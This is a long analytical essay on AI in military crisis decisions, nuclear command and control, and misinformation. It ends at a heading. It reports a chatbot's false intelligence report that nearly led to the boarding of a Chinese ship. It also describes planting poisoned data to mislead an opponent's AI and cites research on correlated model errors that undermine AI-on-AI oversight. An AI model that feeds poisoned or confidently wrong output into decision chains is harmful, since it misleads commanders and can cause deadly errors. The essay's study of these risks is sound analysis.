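Suppose a satellite photographs an opponent's mobile missile launchers leaving their garages, and the government has to decide whether to put its own forces on alert. Software helps from the first step, which is collecting the data. Satellites and drones photograph far more ground than people can look at, so image-recognition programs pick out objects that resemble launchers, ships or aircraft. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the uses included identifying targets and processing surveillance. People still choose what the software looks for, and it may miss a launcher disguised as a grain lorry.

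The next step is to combine the sighting with other information. The main American tool for this is the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources on a digital map. Every American regional command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that Bloomberg saw, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Officers still judge whether two reports describe the same launchers, but they increasingly start from the software's answer.

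After a sighting, someone has to decide whether it deserves a warning. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems for developments that commanders should know about.

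How much an alert means depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a program catches 95 per cent of real attack preparations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other nights. If preparations are real on one night in 1,000, the program will give 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 nights, so an alarm is right about 9 per cent of the time. In a crisis, preparations might be real on one night in 20. The program would then give 4,750 correct alarms and 950 false ones, and an alarm would be right 83 per cent of the time. But a frightened opponent also moves launchers to protect them. If that raises the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent, only one alarm in five is real. A leader with vulnerable weapons, who might strike first at a 30 per cent chance of attack, would strike on the 83 per cent estimate and wait on the 20 per cent one. Satellites cannot provide the starting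 probability or the false-alarm rate in a crisis. People have to estimate them, or the software will contain an assumption that its users may never see.

Assessing the opponent's intent is harder still, and AI has less data to learn from. A program that recognises launchers can train on many thousands of pictures, but the International Crisis Behavior Project has records of only a few hundred crises, each with its own leaders and stakes. Language models can summarise speeches, compare a statement with earlier ones and suggest explanations for a move. The Pentagon offers commercial models to its three million personnel through a service called GenAI.mil, so some staff probably use them this way, but no public document shows how much such summaries influence senior officials' judgements of intent.

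Agent Network also drafts options, the fifth step, and presents them to commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War. Software built on operational data will tend to offer operational choices, such as moving a ship, jamming a radar or striking the launchers. Kennedy's decisive option in 1962 was a secret promise about missiles in Turkey, which no targeting system would have contained. A crisis staff could ask a language model for a wider range of options, but someone has to think of asking for concessions as well as attacks.

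People still make the decisions in a crisis. The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and there is no public record of a government letting software decide whether to go on alert, open fire or make an offer.

Machines have more freedom in the last step, carrying out the order. Air-defence systems have long had automatic modes, because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can respond. The war in Ukraine created a second reason for autonomy, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025) cites this jamming as evidence that armed forces need weapons that can finish an attack alone.

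### The American drive for speed

The Pentagon's plans would bring more AI into each step. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, signed by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. It set up seven leading projects, each with a single accountable manager, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another, Ender's Foundry, speeds up simulations. Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The strategy gives no further detail, but the phrase suggests software that tracks how an opponent reacts to each American move, which would bring AI directly into signalling.

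Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to make new models available within 30 days of their public release and to require contracts that permit "any lawful use". The case for haste is partly reasonable, because a newer model may avoid an older one's mistakes, and an officer who first uses a tool during a crisis will use it badly. But fast replacement also means that officers keep working with software before they have had time to learn how it behaves, and they may have to learn this during a crisis.

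In June, President Donald Trump added a broader order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption but also for reliable and controllable systems, and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. Practice inside the Pentagon is uneven. In the GAO's survey, six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after its release. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring, a staff might not notice that a warning system had started to fail.

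On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise the command, while the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create it under existing law and would need legislation mainly for special budget and buying powers. For now it "remains a concept". A single headquarters could make it easier for a president to learn what autonomous forces are doing in a crisis,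 which George's second principle requires, but it would also have a mission to field more of them.

### China, Russia, NATO and others

NATO is the best documented of the others. It announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for the command that runs its operations, so American and allied headquarters now use closely related software.

Chinese leaders have called for "intelligent" combat forces, but there is little evidence about working systems. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, the American company Meta's language model, to handle military intelligence and support operational decisions. In October 2025 it reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human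 planners. These are researchers' accounts of prototypes. It is reasonable to infer that Chinese staffs use AI to sort and map information as American staffs do, but no public evidence shows whether its output reaches the country's top military leaders.

Much of the public discussion of Russia's systems concerns nuclear weapons. SIPRI describes Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Analysts believe Russia has kept Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack kills the leadership. By most accounts, it relies on sensors, preset rules and a crew of duty officers. Perimeter is older than modern AI, but it shows that governments may automate part of a decision because they fear having no time to make it.

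Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the most disputed case. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

### When does a person decide?

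Machines act under one of three levels of human control. At the first, a person approves each action, as the Pentagon says commanders do with Agent Network. At the second, a person supervises and can step in, like the crew of an air-defence battery in automatic mode, but the crew has real control only if it has time to understand what is happening. At the third, no person is involved once the system is running, for example when a drone loses contact with its operator and completes the attack by itself.

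American policy permits all three. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Someone who worked in the office that rewrote the directive in 2023 writes in War on the Rocks that many officials wrongly believe it bans such weapons or requires a "human in the loop". For some kinds of weapon, it requires two extra reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use. He would rather drop the "loop" wording because it suggests continuous control, which even ordinary guided weapons do not allow. For example, someone who fires a self-guiding missile has made a decision even though nobody can call the missile back.

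NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to revise the directive again, but no new text appears to have become public by early December. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American policy institute CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon.

All of these rules concern single acts, but a crisis decision is a chain of acts. In the launcher example, the president sees one alert, a map, a probability and three options, and picks the second. The president made that decision, but software selected which of several thousand images to pass on, which reports to show with them and what order to list the options in. It also determined when the president had to consider the matter. Even if every item on the screen was accurate, the president may have chosen differently after seeing that half the launchers had gone back to their garages an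 hour later.

One officer told *+972* that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was male. If the account is right, a human approved every strike, but the approval added very little. SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation can similarly bias a leader towards acting in a nuclear crisis.

Experiments suggest that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, depends on experience as well as time. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those who knew more were less likely to. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effect may be much larger or smaller among trained officers under pressure.

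Human staffs also filter what leaders see. Kennedy's advisers never heard about the short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba. It would be unfair to hold software to a standard that no intelligence service has met. Still, Kennedy had six days in which he could ask the analysts what they had left out and hear the navy and the diplomats disagree. A leader using AI needs something similar to keep as much control, such as access to the raw evidence, a second source that does not use the same software, and enough time to reject the advice. When a system offers options within seconds, the leader still has that time but looks slow for using it.

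### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state monitors its nuclear weapons and orders their use. In June 2025 SIPRI found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. Six months later, none of the nine supported a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the states that voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

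Nuclear states objected to the resolution for different reasons. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command and control, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks beyond command and control, and said it overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose.

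The promises also cover different things, which is easy to overlook because all of them use the words "human" and "control" or something close.

| Who | What people should control | Would this rule out unchecked AI filtering of warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution of December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper of 2022 | Every action critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if the filtering is "critical" |
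| China, with the United States, in November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| India, at the UN in October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

India's representative, Manish Tewari, acknowledged that AI in command and control "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But the human-in-the-loop principle he endorsed covers only the final decision. A state could fully comply with it while software assembled all the evidence that an attack was incoming.

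The American position on AI in nuclear decisions has become less clear. In October 2024 President Joe Biden's administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. The White House rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026, and the public text of the replacement does not mention nuclear weapons. Policy may not have changed, since the new order called for a classified annex and Congress had already written a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025. But rivals now have less information for judging whether American officers check the software's output.

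Even a strict promise about nuclear systems would leave out much of the danger. SIPRI points out that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire nuclear or conventional missiles. If one side used AI to plan a cyberattack on such a satellite to win a conventional battle, the other might think the attack was meant to blind it before a nuclear strike.

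*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) reports that, at the end of a week-long UN conference, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of these weapons. The 75 countries have no way to inspect those states for compliance.

### The case that AI helps

Crises often go wrong because leaders know too little, learn things too late or misread the other side, and AI could help with all three problems. Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, divides the possible uses of AI into describing what is happening, predicting what may happen next and recommending a response.

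The best evidence is for AI's use in sorting information. In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps using the Maven system needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between exercises and a war, and it measures labour saved in choosing targets. If AI saved as much labour in reading reports during a crisis, analysts would have more time to debate what the reports mean. The saving would do little good if commanders used it to strike faster.

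Earlier warning is a strong but mostly untested argument for using AI in crises. Kennedy could choose a blockade partly because analysts found the missiles in Cuba early. Software that examined every image on the day it arrived might give a future leader another week to decide. Continuous monitoring can also calm a crisis by confirming that an opponent has sent its launchers back to their garages, which matters more now that New START no longer supplies data on Russian and American forces. But a more sensitive system also raises more false alarms.

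A simpler use of AI is to speed up translation, which was one of the things that delayed Khrushchev's conciliatory letter in 1962. A language model could produce a draft in seconds, and a human translator could then check the few phrases on which the offer depended. This would save more time in a crisis among six governments with several languages. Nobody appears to have measured how often such drafts mislead in real diplomatic exchanges, where a government may have chosen an ambiguous word on purpose.

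AI can also test options. A staff with good simulations could examine many versions of an air strike or a blockade overnight, including what happens if an order arrives late or an ally refuses to take part. Most published figures, including the Xi'an researchers' 48 seconds, measure how fast the simulations run, so they are not evidence that the simulated opponent behaves like the real one.

The most valuable use of AI in a crisis may be prompting leaders to see it from the other side, with the empathy that Wheeler and Williams value. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in a 2024 article that AI should complement human judgement in nuclear crises and never replace it. Before Russia's partial mobilisation in July 1914, an adviser could have asked a system how the order would look to a German general whose war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Advisers sometimes avoid such questions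 because they sound disloyal. However, a system trained mostly on its own side's reports might repeat that side's view of the enemy, and leaders would have trouble telling. It also can't supply the trust that private promises between leaders depend on. So far the benefit rests on argument, and testing it would mean comparing a system's account of an opponent's fears with what that opponent's archives later reveal.

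## How does false information pass through many organisations?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US commanders read an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Nobody in CNN's account set out to deceive anyone, but the mistake looked more reliable each time somebody passed it on.

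### The Chinese ship

The incident began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carries. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site that retold CNN's account in detail, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The report was in a format commanders were used to trusting, and they began to plan an interception.

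Officials stopped the operation after an ordinary check of the evidence behind the report. At the analyst's desk, the same check might have taken a few minutes. No public account explains why officials made the check when they did. If the military routinely makes such a check before any boarding, it has a safeguard that works, though late. But if the check happened only because one officer felt uneasy, the next false report may get through.

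CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may not matter much, since a former senior official described the internal tools to CNN as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The only date given is "this spring". NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that CNN did not say where the ship was bound and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. The Pentagon did not answer CNN either. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that it is also unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, and whether the analyst knew of the error.

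Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on "public reports", according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, so it does not independently confirm the story. Many outlets have carried the story, but they all depend on CNN and its anonymous sources, so together they are no better evidence than CNN alone.

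One of those sources said that the false report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. A Saudi and Chinese team, advised by American experts, eventually searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise and Beijing was furious, but neither side fired. American intelligence could evidently be wrong about a Chinese cargo without any help from AI. In the *Yinhe* dispute, however, there were weeks to negotiate over who would search the ship. In 2026 the military was planning to put armed Americans aboard a Chinese vessel in the middle of a war, and much would have depended on how the crew reacted.

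### How doubt disappears

Organisations shorten a finding as they pass it upwards, and they usually cut the qualifications first. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure of having read a ship's manifest correctly. If that reading is right, the analyst is 80 per cent sure which material an entry refers to, and if that is also right, 70 per cent sure that the material is meant for weapons. The chance that all three judgements are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. The analyst might write that the ship is "probably" carrying weapons parts. A summary for the next headquarters drops "probably", and a commander hears that the ship is carrying weapons parts. Each person has passed on roughly what they received, but the commander now takes a conclusion with about an even chance of being right as fact.

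American intelligence agencies have rules to prevent this. Their main standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption. These rules work when the analyst knows how a conclusion was reached. An analyst who gets the conclusion from a chatbot may not know, because a language model can state a weak inference as confidently as a strong one.

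The report's standard format made things worse. For decades, a report in that format was decent evidence that someone had spent hours following the standard procedure, so readers had some reason to trust it. AI can now produce the same format without that work, so readers' habit of trusting it misleads them.

Details of the ship story changed in a similar way as news outlets repeated it. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* keeps CNN's counts: four sources on the move to intercept the ship, two on the preparations to board it and two on the aircraft. Ynetnews attributes all of it to four sources. Israel National News attributes the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one person, but TechRadar attributes them to two. Descriptions of the cargo also became more alarming. CNN's "components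 of a nuclear weapons program" became "nuclear materials" in one summary and "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. As far as anyone knows, these changes came from haste and compression, not from a chatbot.

False information contributed to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball had told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports based on it. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described the laboratories. A presidential commission found in 2005 that almost all of the intelligence on them came from Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Another of Powell's four sources was a former Iraqi major. The Defense Intelligence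 Agency had already issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but the notice was never linked to his original report.

Warnings also failed in the Iran war. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed between 150 and 200 people, depending on the account. Air Force Times describes preliminary findings that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. A CNN report reposted by Libnanews (2026) gives a harsher account, in which senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

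Better connections between databases would help in the first version but not in the second, in which commanders knew of the doubt and overrode it. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that former officials told Semafor people were at fault. The available evidence seems to support this for the error itself. AI probably contributed by increasing the number of targets that people had to check in a short time. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

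The senators wrote in their letter that good standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can do that, because analysts made errors long before they had AI. A more realistic standard would require reports to show which statements a model inferred and the evidence for them, so that organisations that receive a claim can at least see any reasons to doubt it.

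### When three reports are really one

Curveball's story convinced people partly because it reached them many times. A common-source error is a mistake that several organisations repeat because they rely on the same data or model. Such errors can be badly misleading.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a ship carries weapons parts, or odds of 1 to 99. An agency raises the alarm for 90 per cent of ships that carry parts and 9 per cent of those that don't, so an alarm multiplies the odds by ten. One alarm brings the odds to 10 to 99, a chance of about 9 per cent. If three agencies work independently and all raise the alarm, the odds are 1,000 to 99, a chance of about 91 per cent. But if all three took the claim from one source, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the chance is still about 9 per cent. A leader who treated the three reports as independent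 would wrongly put it at 91 per cent.

Real agencies usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose they work separately but use similar tools, so that once one of them has raised a false alarm, each of the others repeats it half the time instead of 9 per cent of the time. The probability that all three raise a false alarm is then 0.09 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.25 per cent. The probability that all three correctly report a real event is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The ratio is about 32, compared with 1,000 for independent agencies, and the three reports raise the chance that the event is real to only about 25 per cent.

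| Agencies giving the alarm | Independent | Half of false alarms repeated | All from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 37% | 9% |

The starting probability also matters, as it does with the alerts about missile launchers. If only one Chinese cargo ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, three fully independent alarms raise the chance that a particular ship is carrying them to only about 9 per cent.

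Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders decide in crises, expects this problem to spread. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026), she warned that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". She also predicts, according to HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same few models, built from overlapping data. She uses the term "synthetic consensus" for the resulting agreement, which looks independent but comes partly from the shared models.

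Her prediction depends on whether different models make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking wrong answers at random on a four-option test would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did larger and more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their abilities improved.

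The finding comes from exam questions, which are very different from ship manifests, and nobody has published a comparable test on classified intelligence. Still, it weakens the case for checking one chatbot's answer with another. A second model from another company is a better check than the same model used twice, but two models trained on much of the same internet text are less independent than two analysts with different informants.

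A shared model may, however, be more accurate than the separate tools it replaces, and when somebody finds an error, everyone can correct it at once. But several independent tools can be more reliable together even if each is less accurate. Suppose one shared system is wrong on 2 per cent of questions, while three independent systems are each wrong on 5 per cent. The majority of the three would be wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. They would also disagree on roughly one question in seven, which is a useful warning. When the shared system is wrong, all the agencies are wrong together, and no disagreement gives them a reason to check.

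Averaging estimates can hide disagreement. In 2011 President Barack Obama's advisers estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They saw substantially the same intelligence, but their estimates ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. Yarhi-Milo imagines an AI system merging them into a probability of 63.7 per cent. The number looks precise, but it would have hidden from Obama what his advisers disagreed about. She would prefer AI to act as a "benevolent antagonist" that looks for the best competing explanation.

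The same problem occurs between allies. If Washington shares an assessment with London and British analysts include it in their own report, American analysts can mistake that report for independent confirmation. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Because NATO and American headquarters both use Maven, they can share a picture of events more easily but find it harder to check that picture independently.

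An opponent can exploit this by planting one false item where many models will read it. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a site, the Hanover Institute, that publishes around a dozen unsigned articles every few days on subjects such as Gaza, all with questions as headlines. The chatbot in the ship case mixed public sources with secret ones, so material like this could in principle end up in an intelligence report. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a more direct method: China's army teaches troops to feed poisoned data to an enemy's AI. It also teaches them to spot when their own machines are wrong.

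### Would people notice the mistake?

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why people let such errors through. The largest security experiment on it is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which participants identified aircraft, and some could then change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People who knew a little about AI over-relied on it most, while those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also made a difference.

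Over-reliance on AI by people with a little experience of it matters most in armed forces that have just introduced chatbots. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil within five months of its launch and entered tens of millions of prompts. Many of them probably know only a little about AI. If one answer in 10,000 contained a serious error that the user missed, ten million prompts would produce a thousand such errors.

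Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They first showed participants images of dead and injured civilians to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of pictures of enemies and civilians, and decided whether one of them was an enemy and whether to fire a simulated missile at it. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. The participants were students and online volunteers, not soldiers.

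Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a different result in three experiments in the Netherlands, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants. People followed advice from an algorithm no more than identical advice from a human expert. This suggests that some apparent deference to machines is deference to advice in general.

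That fits the ship case better than simple automation bias does. The experiments test people who know a machine is advising them. The analyst knew this and may well have trusted the chatbot too much. But officials learned only at the last moment that AI had produced the report, so the commanders who prepared to board the ship were trusting a colleague and a familiar format. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had included a note that AI was involved.

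Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the tools also push analysts to publish faster, and that younger analysts who grew up with them question them less. Horowitz and Kahn's results support the second claim only partly, because their study measured what people know about AI rather than how habitually they use it.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Ordinary people were the main audience for false information in the most serious recent crisis between nuclear-armed states. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. The next day India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system, and over the following two weeks Indian and Pakistani troops exchanged fire at night across the line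 that separates them in Kashmir.

India first struck shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, hitting nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Some accounts give the date as 6 May, as it still was in Washington. India said it had attacked only militant camps and no military facilities, and called the operation "non-escalatory". Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians. It also claimed to have shot down five Indian jets in an air battle that night. India's most senior officer did not admit losses until 31 May, and gave no number.

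On 8 May India attacked Pakistani air defences, including a radar at Lahore. India said it was responding to Pakistani drones and missiles aimed at military targets in 15 places, but Pakistan denied launching any. India then reported some 300 to 400 Pakistani drones across 36 places on the night of 8–9 May. Early on 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is near the headquarters that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases the same morning. At 3.35 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's head of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop fighting at 5 p.m. Each side reported violations that evening, but the truce held.

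Fabricated material appeared throughout the crisis. One video seemed to show the Pakistani military's spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two jets. It combined a synthetic voice with footage of a 2024 press conference, and several Indian outlets treated it as real. An AI-generated picture of a ruined cricket stadium in Rawalpindi drew millions of views. An official Pakistani account posted a scene from a video game as combat footage.

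The most dramatic falsehoods did not require AI. On the night of 8–9 May, Indian television channels announced that the navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, and some reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. A Washington Post investigation traced the story of a coup to a WhatsApp message from someone at India's state broadcaster, which a journalist passed on and other newsrooms repeated. A viewer changing channels could mistake the repeated rumour for independent confirmation.

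Foreign governments carried messages in private. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, on 9 May, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, the next day. Senior Saudi and Iranian officials visited both capitals during the week. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either country did, and Pakistan thanked him. India has maintained ever since that the two armies settled the matter directly, partly because it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir. Both accounts could be true, since American officials could have persuaded each side that the other was ready to stop before army officers arranged the details. Research on mediation finds that having several go-betweens does least harm when all of them want the fighting to end, as they did here.

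No public evidence shows that a fake changed a military decision in those four days. The relevant records are secret, but there is reason to think none did. Each air force knew which of its own aircraft had returned, and neither needed social media to find out whether Karachi was on fire. Official falsehoods and denials about drones and losses may have been harder to see through than any forgery.

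Fakes may have made the fighting harder to stop. Many Indians went to bed on 8 May believing that their forces were close to total victory, and a truce two days later looked to some of them like surrender. Trolls abused Vikram Misri, the diplomat who announced it, and his family so heavily that he locked his X account. He would have faced some abuse without the fakes. The Indian government accepted the truce, but a weaker government might have hesitated.

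In its 2025 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accused China of exploiting the confusion as a third party by using fake accounts to spread AI-generated pictures of wreckage from India's French-built Rafale jets. It said China wanted to help sell its own fighters.

### Who can check a fake in time?

In the Iran war of 2026, a widely shared video appeared to show the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in flames. The news agency AFP traced it to a clip made with a Google video model and posted in August 2025, according to Particle's *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*. A second clip used real footage of a 2020 fire on another ship in San Diego. Central Command replied with photographs of the carrier. CBS News' *Disinformation campaign uses fake footage to claim attack on USS Eisenhower* describes a similar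 hoax in 2024, which pro-Chinese and pro-Russian accounts amplified.

The American navy could never have believed these videos, because it could call the ship. Allies, markets and the public had to wait for an answer, and an allied government deciding whether to open its airspace might have had to act before one came. So the danger is greatest for governments that have a stake in an event but cannot observe it themselves.

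Officials sometimes believe fabricated reports. In December 2016 a website published an invented threat by an Israeli defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In May 2025, a few days after the truce with India, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the senate that the Daily Telegraph had praised the country's air force. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn showed that the claim came from a fabricated front page.

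In 2008 a fake phone call changed what armed forces did. On 28 November, while Indian commandos were still fighting gunmen in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, Dawn reported the following week. An Indian officer who saw armed Pakistani jets on patrol and didn't know about the call could have mistaken them for the start of an attack. The alarm eased after the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang the real Mukherjee, who told her he hadn't made the call. The hoaxer used only a telephone and his own voice, but software can now copy a particular minister's voice.

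## Can automated responses escalate faster than people can stop them?

The hoax call of 2008 did little harm partly because there was time for a genuine call to correct the mistake. Automated systems can respond within a second, so two sides that relied on them could exchange many attacks before anyone made a call.

A defensive program usually follows a rule about how much force to use when it detects an attack. Suppose a program in state A detects an intrusion into a military network and disables the server it came from. State B's program treats the loss of its server as an attack and disables two of A's. A's program then treats this as a new attack, because nothing in its data shows that B was responding. Both programs are working as designed. By the time an officer in A understands the first alarm, each state's log may list dozens of attacks by the other.

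One government alone may not be able to stop an exchange of automated responses. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless all sides can halt their systems. Whether that is right depends on how strongly each side responds and how many sides there are.

### A model of the exchange

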